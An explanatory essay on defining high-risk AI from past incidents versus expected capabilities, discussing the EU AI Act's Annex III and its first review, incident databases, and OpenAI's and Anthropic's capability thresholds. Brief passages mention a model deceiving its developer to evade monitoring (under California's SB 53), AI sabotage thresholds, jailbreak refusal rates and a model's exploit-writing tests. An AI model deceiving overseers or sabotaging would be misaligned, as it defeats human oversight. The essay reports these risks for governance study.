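# Defining High-Risk AI by Past Incidents or by Expected Capabilities

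## What do backward-looking and forward-looking risk categories mean?

A high-risk category is a class of systems, products or activities that could do serious harm, so a law or company policy attaches extra duties to them. In artificial intelligence, those duties include testing, record-keeping and human supervision. A category is backward-looking if the people who define it work from harm that has already happened, and forward-looking if they work from harm they judge possible, whether or not it has occurred yet. Regulators of medicines, illegal drugs and banks faced the same choice long before AI came along.

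The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across most of the economy, lists high-risk uses in *Annex III*. One is software meant to "analyse and filter job applications", such as a program that sorts CVs for an employer. The European Commission interprets this entry to include a job agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies, since the ranking directly affects whom the agency puts forward. The reason legislators gave in the EU AI Act's *Recital 57*, part of the law's preamble, is that such systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", for example against women, disabled people or certain age groups.

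OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took a very different approach in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, setting a rule based on what a model could do without waiting for an AI-assisted attack. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI committed to having strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

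### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from older safety rules. After a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, Perset and Aranda (2024) adapted this vocabulary to AI in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They list four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure such as the power supply; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. A biased filter that turns away an applicant causes the third kind.

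An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify a near miss as a hazard because it came close to causing harm but did not.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions of "incident" now in use and finds no agreement on whether unrealised harm counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, accepts events of "near harm", while the AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, falls in between. It requires developers to report some events in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that demonstrably raises the risk of catastrophe. The narrow sense of "incident",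 which covers only harm that has occurred, is more useful for comparing risk categories because the broad sense blurs the line between past and possible harm.

That line can be hard to draw in practice. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If so, the best-known case of biased hiring software was a near miss. But Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, so some women may well have been passed over because of it.

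Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Perset and Aranda's example is a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose one fault injures 1,000 people every year, and a disaster that would injure a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Both carry the same expected harm, 1,000 injuries a year. But after ten years the records will show 10,000 people injured by the fault, and there is a 99% chance (0.999 to the tenth power) that they will show none injured by the disaster. A regulator who waits for cases will therefore find the fault and almost certainly overlook the disaster. If she doesn't wait, she can hardly tell from the empty record whether the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, one in a million, or zero.

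A category also needs a boundary. A category based on use is defined by a description, such as software that filters job applications. A category based on ability includes the models above a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

### Evidence and object

The CV entry and the weapons threshold differ in two ways. The entry is based on recorded harm from CV filters, while the threshold is based on expected harm from help with weapons. The entry also classifies a use, whereas the threshold classifies a model's ability. People often treat these two differences as one and assume that lists of uses are backward-looking and thresholds are forward-looking.

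The layout of the AI Act encourages this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risk but regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, according to their capabilities. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, recounts that the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models and that legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must now evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents.

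Yet Annex III also includes a use that legislators listed because of expected harm. It covers AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU AI Act's *Recital 55* justifies this listing on the grounds that a failure "may put at risk the life and health of persons at large scale". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* likewise traces the listing of energy grids and transport to their potential for serious disruption.

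The reverse combination also exists, where a category is defined by a system's abilities but based on past harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, the ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts. A system falls under the ban because of what it generates, regardless of the sector or setting in which it is used. Sexual deepfakes of real women had already circulated online since 2017. This is an outright ban rather than a high-risk listing, and what a system generates is a cruder criterion than a measured score, but the category is still defined by ability.

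| | Harm already recorded | Harm judged possible |
|---|---|---|
| **A use** | Software that filters job applications | AI safety components in water, power and traffic systems |
| **An ability** | Systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent | Models that could help a novice make a biological weapon |

Each of the four cells draws on both past evidence and forecasts, and its label shows which one it mainly relies on. The CV entry is classed as backward-looking, but the "historical patterns" behind it are largely the work of human recruiters, so it also includes a forecast that software which learns from past hiring will repeat it. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to weigh both harm already caused and how widely people are likely to use the system when it considers adding a use to Annex III.

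The mixture also makes it harder to check a category against events. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of realised incidents as an open problem. A scheme meant to cover everything that might go wrong will have categories with no recorded cases, and an empty category could mean that the technology is safe, that a rule worked or that nobody reported the harm.

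### Four questions for any category

Which approach works better depends on the results each produces. The following questions apply to a list of banned drugs as well as to an AI law.

1. Did a category name the harm before the first serious case?
2. Did naming it create a duty?
3. Was the duty in force when the harm came?
4. What did the category cost?

For the first question, a category counts as naming a harm only if it is specific enough that a developer or user could have known it applied to them. A clause warning that AI may endanger health does not count, because it covers every future medical accident without helping anyone avoid one.

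"Serious" is also hard to define. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident as one that involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They acknowledge that the judgement depends heavily on context, and that small incidents can add up to a serious one. For example, ten thousand unfair rejections by a CV filter would surely qualify, even though a single one hardly would. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so two careful people could date the first serious case years apart, and any verdict that depends on that date deserves less confidence.

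The second and third questions matter because naming a harm is easier than bringing rules against it into force. The Commission put recruitment software on its proposed high-risk list in April 2021. The law was published in July 2024, and most of its rules were due to apply in August 2026. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply in practice, and legislators cited the delay when they postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament now says the duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Even then, as Cobalt points out, a system already on the market must comply only if its design changes substantially, and the regulation does not define "substantially". An employer who discriminates in the meantime still breaks equality law, but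 that duty predates the high-risk category and does not depend on it.

The fourth question, cost, includes the money spent on compliance, delays, and the useful products that nobody builds because of the rule.

The answers sort harms into four outcomes. The best is *caught in advance*, where a category named the harm and a duty already in force before the first serious case prevented or reduced the damage. *Named but not prevented* means that the harm happened anyway because the category carried no duty, the duty started too late, or people ignored it. If an AI controller at a waterworks failed badly tomorrow, the case would belong here, because the AI Act has named the danger but the duties are a year away. *Caught after harm* means that a category covered the harm only once serious cases were known, as with the ban on intimate images. Such a category may still protect many later victims.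 A harm is *missed* if no category covered it before or after the first serious case.

### Quiet years, hindsight and famous cases

All those outcomes require that the harm occurred, or that somebody can show it would have. If the harm never occurs, either the category worked or it was a false alarm, meaning that it imposed burdens to prevent a harm that would not have occurred anyway.

Years without an attack do little to show whether safeguards work, are useless, or address a danger that never existed. Suppose that the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were one in a hundred each year without safeguards, and one in a thousand with good ones. The probability of a decade without an attack would be about 99% if the safeguards work and about 90% if they are useless, so ten such years would shift the odds in favour of working safeguards by a factor of only 1.1. If there was never any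 danger, a decade without an attack is certain, so the same record very slightly favours that explanation over working safeguards. Supporters and critics of a forward-looking category can therefore both maintain their positions through many years without an attack.

Comparing similar countries helps when only one of them imposed a duty. Near misses also help, because a safeguard that stops real attempts should produce records of blocked attempts, and few such records should exist if the risk was a false alarm. AI has little of this data. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

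Hindsight especially distorts the first question. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who were not. People who look back at a disaster tend to find a memo that seems to have predicted it, without looking for the many memos that predicted something else. The best protection is to accept only dated, published categories as evidence of foresight, and to count the warnings that did not come true along with those that did.

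The choice of cases can also bias an assessment of foresight. Disasters become famous because nobody prevented them, so a collection of famous disasters makes foresight look less effective than it is. It also leaves out false alarms, and so understates the burden of acting on wrong predictions. These errors bias the assessment in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

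Larger collections have their own bias towards harms that somebody noticed, because the OECD's incident monitor works from news reports and the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public. A rejected applicant, for example, seldom learns that a program made the decision. Operators with full access to their own systems also miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A percentage of harms "caught" would mean very little if it were calculated from records like these. Individual cases are better evidence of where a category failed, for instance because nobody had named the harm or the duty came too late.

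## How is a high-risk category built from past incidents?

A regulator who builds a category from past harm starts by collecting reports. She merges those that describe the same event and codes each event by the harm it did and the use of AI that led to it. Then she compares the severity of these harms with that of the uses already on her list and decides whether to add any new ones. In the European Union, most of the reports come from databases of news stories, and the AI Act sets out how the Commission must make the comparison and the decision. The Commission finished its first full round in May 2026 and added no uses to the high-risk list.

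### From news stories to coded incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database. They accept reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of this work. The software finds news coverage of AI, groups articles about the same event and classifies each group. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents.

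The two collections have very different totals. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the high-risk list, the OECD monitor recorded 3,791 between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. That is about 223 events a month, nearly as many as the database recorded in a year. Both draw on the same world news, so the gap must come largely from how they gather and sort it.

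Merging reports is difficult because a single entry can stand for one victim or for thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases where chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests, so most of the increase probably comes from the other three, which drew on broader material such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. A regulator could report that the harm grew sixfold by counting entries, or at least five-thousand-fold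 by using the estimated number of conversations.

How a coder classifies an incident determines which part of the law applies to it. For example, a fake video of a politician might spread in the week before an election. A coder could file it as an unlabelled deepfake, which falls under the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. She could also file it as an attempt to sway voters, which is a high-risk use in Annex III, or as harmful manipulation, which Article 5 bans. The right category depends on who built the system and for what purpose, details that short news summaries often leave out.

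### What the law allows the Commission to add

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an online copy of the provision, sets two conditions for adding a use to Annex III. The system's provider must intend it for one of the areas that the annex already covers. The system must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already listed.

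The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria to judge the risk. Only criterion (e) directly concerns harm already done, and it also covers "significant concerns" about likely harm if reports or documented allegations support them. Criterion (b) covers both past and expected use of the system. Criterion (f) covers potential harm, including its possible intensity and the number of people it could affect.

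The other eight describe the system and its setting:

- the purpose the provider intends
- the data it processes
- how far it acts on its own, and whether a person can overrule it
- whether people can avoid its decisions
- how much power its user has over them
- how easily someone can reverse the outcome
- what benefits it brings
- how well existing law already deals with the risk

So the law doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed. If landlords across Europe began screening tenants with AI and nobody had yet reported a wrongful refusal, criterion (e) would count for little. But tenants could hardly opt out, landlords would hold most of the power, and a family that lost a flat could not easily get it back. The Commission could list the software on those grounds if it judged the risk to be as great as that of a use already listed.

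Article 7 requires a new use to be at least as risky as those already listed in Annex III, but it doesn't say which one to compare it with. The list includes CV filters as well as safety systems for water and power. If the standard is the mildest listed use, a great many others qualify, but hardly any do if it is the gravest. The European Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in choosing the comparison. In its review, it compared AI cameras that catch traffic offences with the other law-enforcement uses on the list. It judged the cameras less risky because they mostly concern administrative offences, which have milder consequences than criminal ones. Comparing uses within the same area seems sensible, but it makes the original drafters' choices the standard for later additions.

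The limit to existing areas is stricter. The eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, the Commission can act through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislators have given it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus, lets such an act take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

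Adding a ninth area to the annex would require new legislation. RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, a copy of the review clause, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the annex needs new areas. None of the current headings names companionship or mental health, so a companion app could stay off the list for years even if the evidence against it were overwhelming.

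The Commission may not be able to change the list of high-risk uses yet. The copy of Article 7 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the article's starting date, the same day the duties for listed uses begin. But under the amended law, the Commission's five-year mandate to change the list runs from 1 August 2024, and the yearly reviews don't depend on either the power or the duties being in effect.

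### The first review

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review and planned to finish in April. When the Commission adopted the report on 20 May 2026, the newest incident data in it were almost a year old, because the analysis covered incidents only up to 31 May 2025.

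Besides the incidents, the European Commission drew on talks with national governments and on a public consultation in June and July 2025. Many governments saw no need to change Annex III, and seven said so in writing. They thought it was too early to judge the list because its duties had not begun to apply. The consultation received 547 responses, about a fifth of which included requests for new or wider entries in the annex. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so support for leaving it unchanged is weaker than it appears.

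Officials then sorted all 3,791 incidents into six bins.

| Bin | Typical contents | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act | Privacy breaches, copyright disputes, military AI | Almost half, including incidents that other EU laws cover |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles | 10% |
| Transparency rules (Article 50) | Deepfakes without a watermark | Not given |
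| Hypothetical risks | Reports of dangers that had not yet caused harm | Not given |
| Possible bans (Article 5) | Live facial recognition, sexual deepfakes, scams | 20% |
| Possible high-risk uses (Annex III) | CV scanning, benefit-fraud checks, tracking of migrants | 10% |

The European Commission gave only rough shares because, it said, the database's brief summaries often didn't allow accurate sorting. It analyzed about 30% of the incidents more closely, two-thirds of them (roughly 760) for possible bans and one-third (roughly 380) for Annex III. By subtraction, the transparency and hypothetical bins together held a little over a tenth of the total.

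The Commission excluded hypothetical cases before it compared severity, keeping only events in which damage had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur. This test is narrower than the one in Article 7, which requires the Commission to consider potential harm. Reports of dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone are surely relevant to potential harm, even if many turn out to be speculation. Governments and members of the public could still raise such dangers in the consultations, but the Commission often answered that it had no evidence of harm.

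Many of the roughly 380 incidents relevant to Annex III involved uses already on the list. In one group, an algorithm flagged people on housing benefit as possible fraudsters, which led to needless investigations. Other incidents fell within a listed area but matched no listed use. The largest group the Commission singled out was political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. The Commission postponed a decision, partly because other EU laws cover political advertising and online platforms, and promised to explain in its guidelines when a system used this way counts as intended to influence voters.

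The European Commission treated most of the public's suggestions in a similar way. People pointed to software that screens tenants, decides who gets a phone or energy contract, sets the terms of car or home insurance, or collects debts. They also asked about systems that guide forced evacuations and lockdowns. The Commission left some of these questions to its guidelines and said it would gather data on "actual harms" before considering changes to the entries on essential services. Tenant screening therefore has to wait until harms occur or are better recorded, even though it might well qualify under Article 7 before anyone has been harmed.

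One government asked whether self-help chatbots that offer emotional support should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that some are medical devices, which already face strict rules, and that the most harmful may fall under the ban on manipulation. Most of the others don't match any listed high-risk use. The Commission promised to monitor them "in the coming years", along with the AI companions that many consultation respondents had raised.

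Several respondents wanted the critical infrastructure part of the list to include other systems that keep services running, not just safety components. The Commission flagged the idea for monitoring. Less than two months later, European Union legislators instead narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Digital Omnibus. The new definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

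The clearest gap the European Commission found was that Article 5, the list of bans, did not yet cover systems for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Legislators banned these systems in July. For scams, the Commission decided to wait to see how national authorities interpret the requirement that financial harm be "significant".

### When no incidents means no listing

In some cases the European Commission cited a lack of incidents as a reason not to add a system to the high-risk list. One government had raised concerns about AI that tailors lessons to each student. The Commission concluded that when people use such a system to teach themselves, the risk is usually lower than for the listed uses, partly because it had identified no incidents. Another government wanted to include systems that help authorities decide who may drive, own a gun or work with explosives. The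 Commission found "scant evidence" for including them and left the matter for further monitoring.

The Commission's reasoning about emotion recognition is weaker. Some respondents wanted to ban software that is said to read migrants' feelings, which is already on the high-risk list. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But nobody could have had that evidence, since the rules had never applied.

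One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or threaten fundamental rights. The European Commission answered that existing EU law, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and it flagged the idea for further monitoring. The Digital Omnibus added no such ban. A criminal who writes malware with AI is already breaking the law, but the proposal would have added a duty on the companies that sell or supply such systems.

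The second yearly review is due in 2026, and the Commission had apparently not published it by early December. The final guidelines, which the law originally required by 2 February 2026, had not appeared either, although the Commission has postponed several questions until they do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, the day before the review. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

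### Reports without a denominator

Even a prompt review would reproduce the biases in its records. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases that rely on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian will be in the news the same day, while a credit model that slightly overcharges a million borrowers may never be, even if it does more damage in total.

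The number of reports also depends on how readily people report a harm, how much they use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. Suppose a database records ten injuries from a product in one year and fifteen in the next. If use has tripled from one million sessions to three million, the recorded rate has halved, from ten injuries per million sessions to five. Without the number of sessions, a regulator would see only a 50% increase in injuries and might tighten the rules on a product that was getting safer.

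Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately. An analyst first writes a precise question, naming the people at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. She then estimates how harm and use have each changed, from official data if they exist and otherwise from partial sources such as surveys. If use has grown and harm has grown faster, she classifies the problem as "escalating". If use has grown but harm per use has fallen, she classifies it as "mitigating". If experts cannot agree on an estimate, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, she is supposed to give no answer.

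This is a clear improvement on raw counts, but it works best when the bias in reporting stays about the same from year to year, and newspapers' interest in AI has changed a lot since 2022. If reporters miss nine cases in ten every year, the trend will still be right, but if lawsuits and headlines lead them to miss only five in ten the next year, the records will show a fivefold increase even though the harm hasn't changed.

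Reports that companies must file by law would help, though mainly for uses already on the list. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. Once the duty applies, the Commission should learn much more about CV filters, which are on the list, than about tenant screening, which isn't. For the uses it is still deciding about, it will continue to rely largely on the news.

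### What a clean record allows

Statisticians have a simple rule for judging safety from a record with no harm. If nobody has suffered harm in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, explained this rule to doctors.

To derive the rule, let *p* be the probability that a single trial causes harm, and assume that *p* is constant and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* harmless trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. Because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one harmful trial would have been more than 95%.

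Suppose a developer has followed a million sessions with a new AI system and found no harm in any of them. The upper bound on the rate of harm is then three events per million sessions. A service with 100 million users reaches a billion sessions when each user averages ten, and at that rate there would be 3,000 harmful events. The true number might be zero, but a million harmless sessions are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one harmful event per billion sessions, the developer would need three billion harmless sessions.

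That calculation assumes somebody checked every session. If only one in a hundred harmful events reaches the press, a million sessions without a news report provide only as much evidence as 10,000 checked ones. The bound rises to 300 in a million, or 300,000 events in a billion sessions. For self-teaching software, the Commission gave neither the number of sessions nor the share of harms that people report. Finding no incidents was therefore compatible with almost any rate of harm that was too dull or too scattered to make the news.

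The rule also assumes that future sessions will be like past ones. A new model can behave differently from the one that produced the clean record. Someone looking for a way to do damage is also unlike ordinary users, so millions of recipe requests provide very little evidence about his sessions.

None of this weakens the evidence from harms that did occur. One well-documented case proves that a harm is possible, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a minimum for the true total.

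### Causes that only accidents reveal

People who favour working from incidents can reasonably reply that real events expose causes that theorists overlook. After an accident, investigators can find a combination of faults that no forecaster had listed because none had imagined it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Many people had predicted that self-driving cars would sometimes kill pedestrians, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found specific faults in the car's software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had also made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Engineers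 can use findings like these to fix the car, but they couldn't have found these faults from a general warning about pedestrians.

Lawyers learned something similar from sexual deepfakes. The AI Act had banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, so that they cause significant harm. When the European Commission compared real cases with that wording, it concluded that the ban did not apply, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A woman whose face appears in a fake video may never have used the system that made it.

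How much people learn from an incident depends on how closely someone investigates it. The first news stories about Herzberg reported that she had died and that the car had been driving itself. The Board published its findings about the software in November 2019, twenty months later, after its investigators had examined the car's data. Most incidents in the AI databases never get that kind of investigation, so a regulator can learn from the entries which uses have gone wrong, but not why.

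## How is a high-risk category built from expected capabilities?

A forward-looking category covers a harm that may never have happened, so there may be no past cases to count. The people defining it start with the outcome they want to prevent, describe how someone could cause it, and look for the step where attackers now get stuck. They ask what a model would have to do to get attackers past that step. Then they find a test for that ability, decide what result is too high, and choose a safeguard to apply when a model reaches it.

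The companies that develop the most advanced models have built most of these categories themselves. OpenAI's cybersecurity category is a useful example because the company has had to use every level of it. OpenAI first treated a model as having reached the High level in February 2026, and it placed another at the Critical level that September.

### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, the worst outcome OpenAI describes is a single attacker causing a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

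The next step is to build a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular actor or system could cause a particular harm. Suppose a small criminal gang wants to black out a region. It has to get into the grid operator's network, move from the office computers to the machines that control the power, and stay hidden until it can shut them down. A careful operator fixes known flaws quickly, so the gang will probably need a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Finding one in well-protected software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, can take skilled people months. Few gangs have such people, but an AI model that could do their work would remove that obstacle.

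OpenAI describes this ability at two levels. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In a shorter summary, OpenAI says High models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical models could open unprecedented routes.

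OpenAI can't test models on real power grids, so it relies on automated proxy tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as trials by human experts. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI treats each round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and methods for drawing out its abilities.

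OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

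None of these tests quite matches the definition of Critical. A perfect score can't show how far a model is above the threshold, and one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the level seems reasonable, since much critical infrastructure runs on similar software, but OpenAI still had to use judgement to draw that conclusion from the scores.

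OpenAI had begun to act before it reached that conclusion. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It had done this with earlier thresholds too, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to meet Californian and EU law. In practice, then, safeguards can begin below the written threshold. This is sensible if missing a threshold would do more harm than an unnecessary delay.

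Under the 2025 framework, a High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. For Astra, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, monitored its reasoning and actions, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors had to deal with the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, but OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025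 wording.

### What the five criteria leave out

OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The nuclear example in this table is OpenAI's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI ability to a severe harm | A general unease about AI that nobody can turn into a sequence of events |
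| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Help with nuclear weapons, which researchers can't fully study without classified information |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A CV filter that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Scam emails of the kind criminals already sent in bulk |
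| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly put right | A credit model that slightly overcharges borrowers until somebody corrects it |

A nuclear explosion would easily meet the severity criterion, yet OpenAI put this danger among its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. Under these criteria, a danger can receive weaker treatment partly because it is hard to test, although OpenAI also gave other reasons for its decision, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

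A harm can count as "net new" even when the kind of attack already exists, if its scale or the actor behind it is new. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, existed long before 2021, but if a model allowed one novice to attack a thousand companies in a week, both the scale and the actor would be new. The High level would make little sense without this allowance, because it concerns existing kinds of attack.

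The severity criterion excludes most incidents in the databases, and the last criterion excludes damage that builds up slowly and can still be put right. Databases that rely on news also tend to miss slow, scattered harms. The credit model in the table could therefore fall outside both kinds of category, because its harms are unlikely to make the news and are too easy to correct to meet OpenAI's last criterion.

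No criterion requires a past incident. OpenAI says in a footnote that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards "to reduce the risk of harms that have never been realized". In its 2026 review of the high-risk list, the European Commission instead set hypothetical cases aside before comparing severity.

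The severity bar has had little influence on the thresholds. OpenAI's legal compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and 50 deaths is at least 40 times fewer than the "thousands" in the severity bar. Yet the upper two of the document's three cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived the abilities in those definitions strictly from the harm, such a large difference in harm should have changed them.

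### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw their lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four "capability or usage" thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets them at:

- significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe
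- the ability to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind
- heavy reliance on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- full automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons, where fast progress could threaten international security

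The sabotage threshold shows why Anthropic uses the word "usage". A model that may fall below the threshold when it helps pupils with homework is above it once an AI company lets it write code and train its successors. Anthropic is classifying the situation in which a model is used as well as the model's abilities, much as the EU does in Annex III.

Cyberattacks are not on the list. In version 2.2, Anthropic named cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment", and it removed them in version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic gave no reason and suggest that it may consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", a higher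 bar than OpenAI's. However, Anthropic did set out tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

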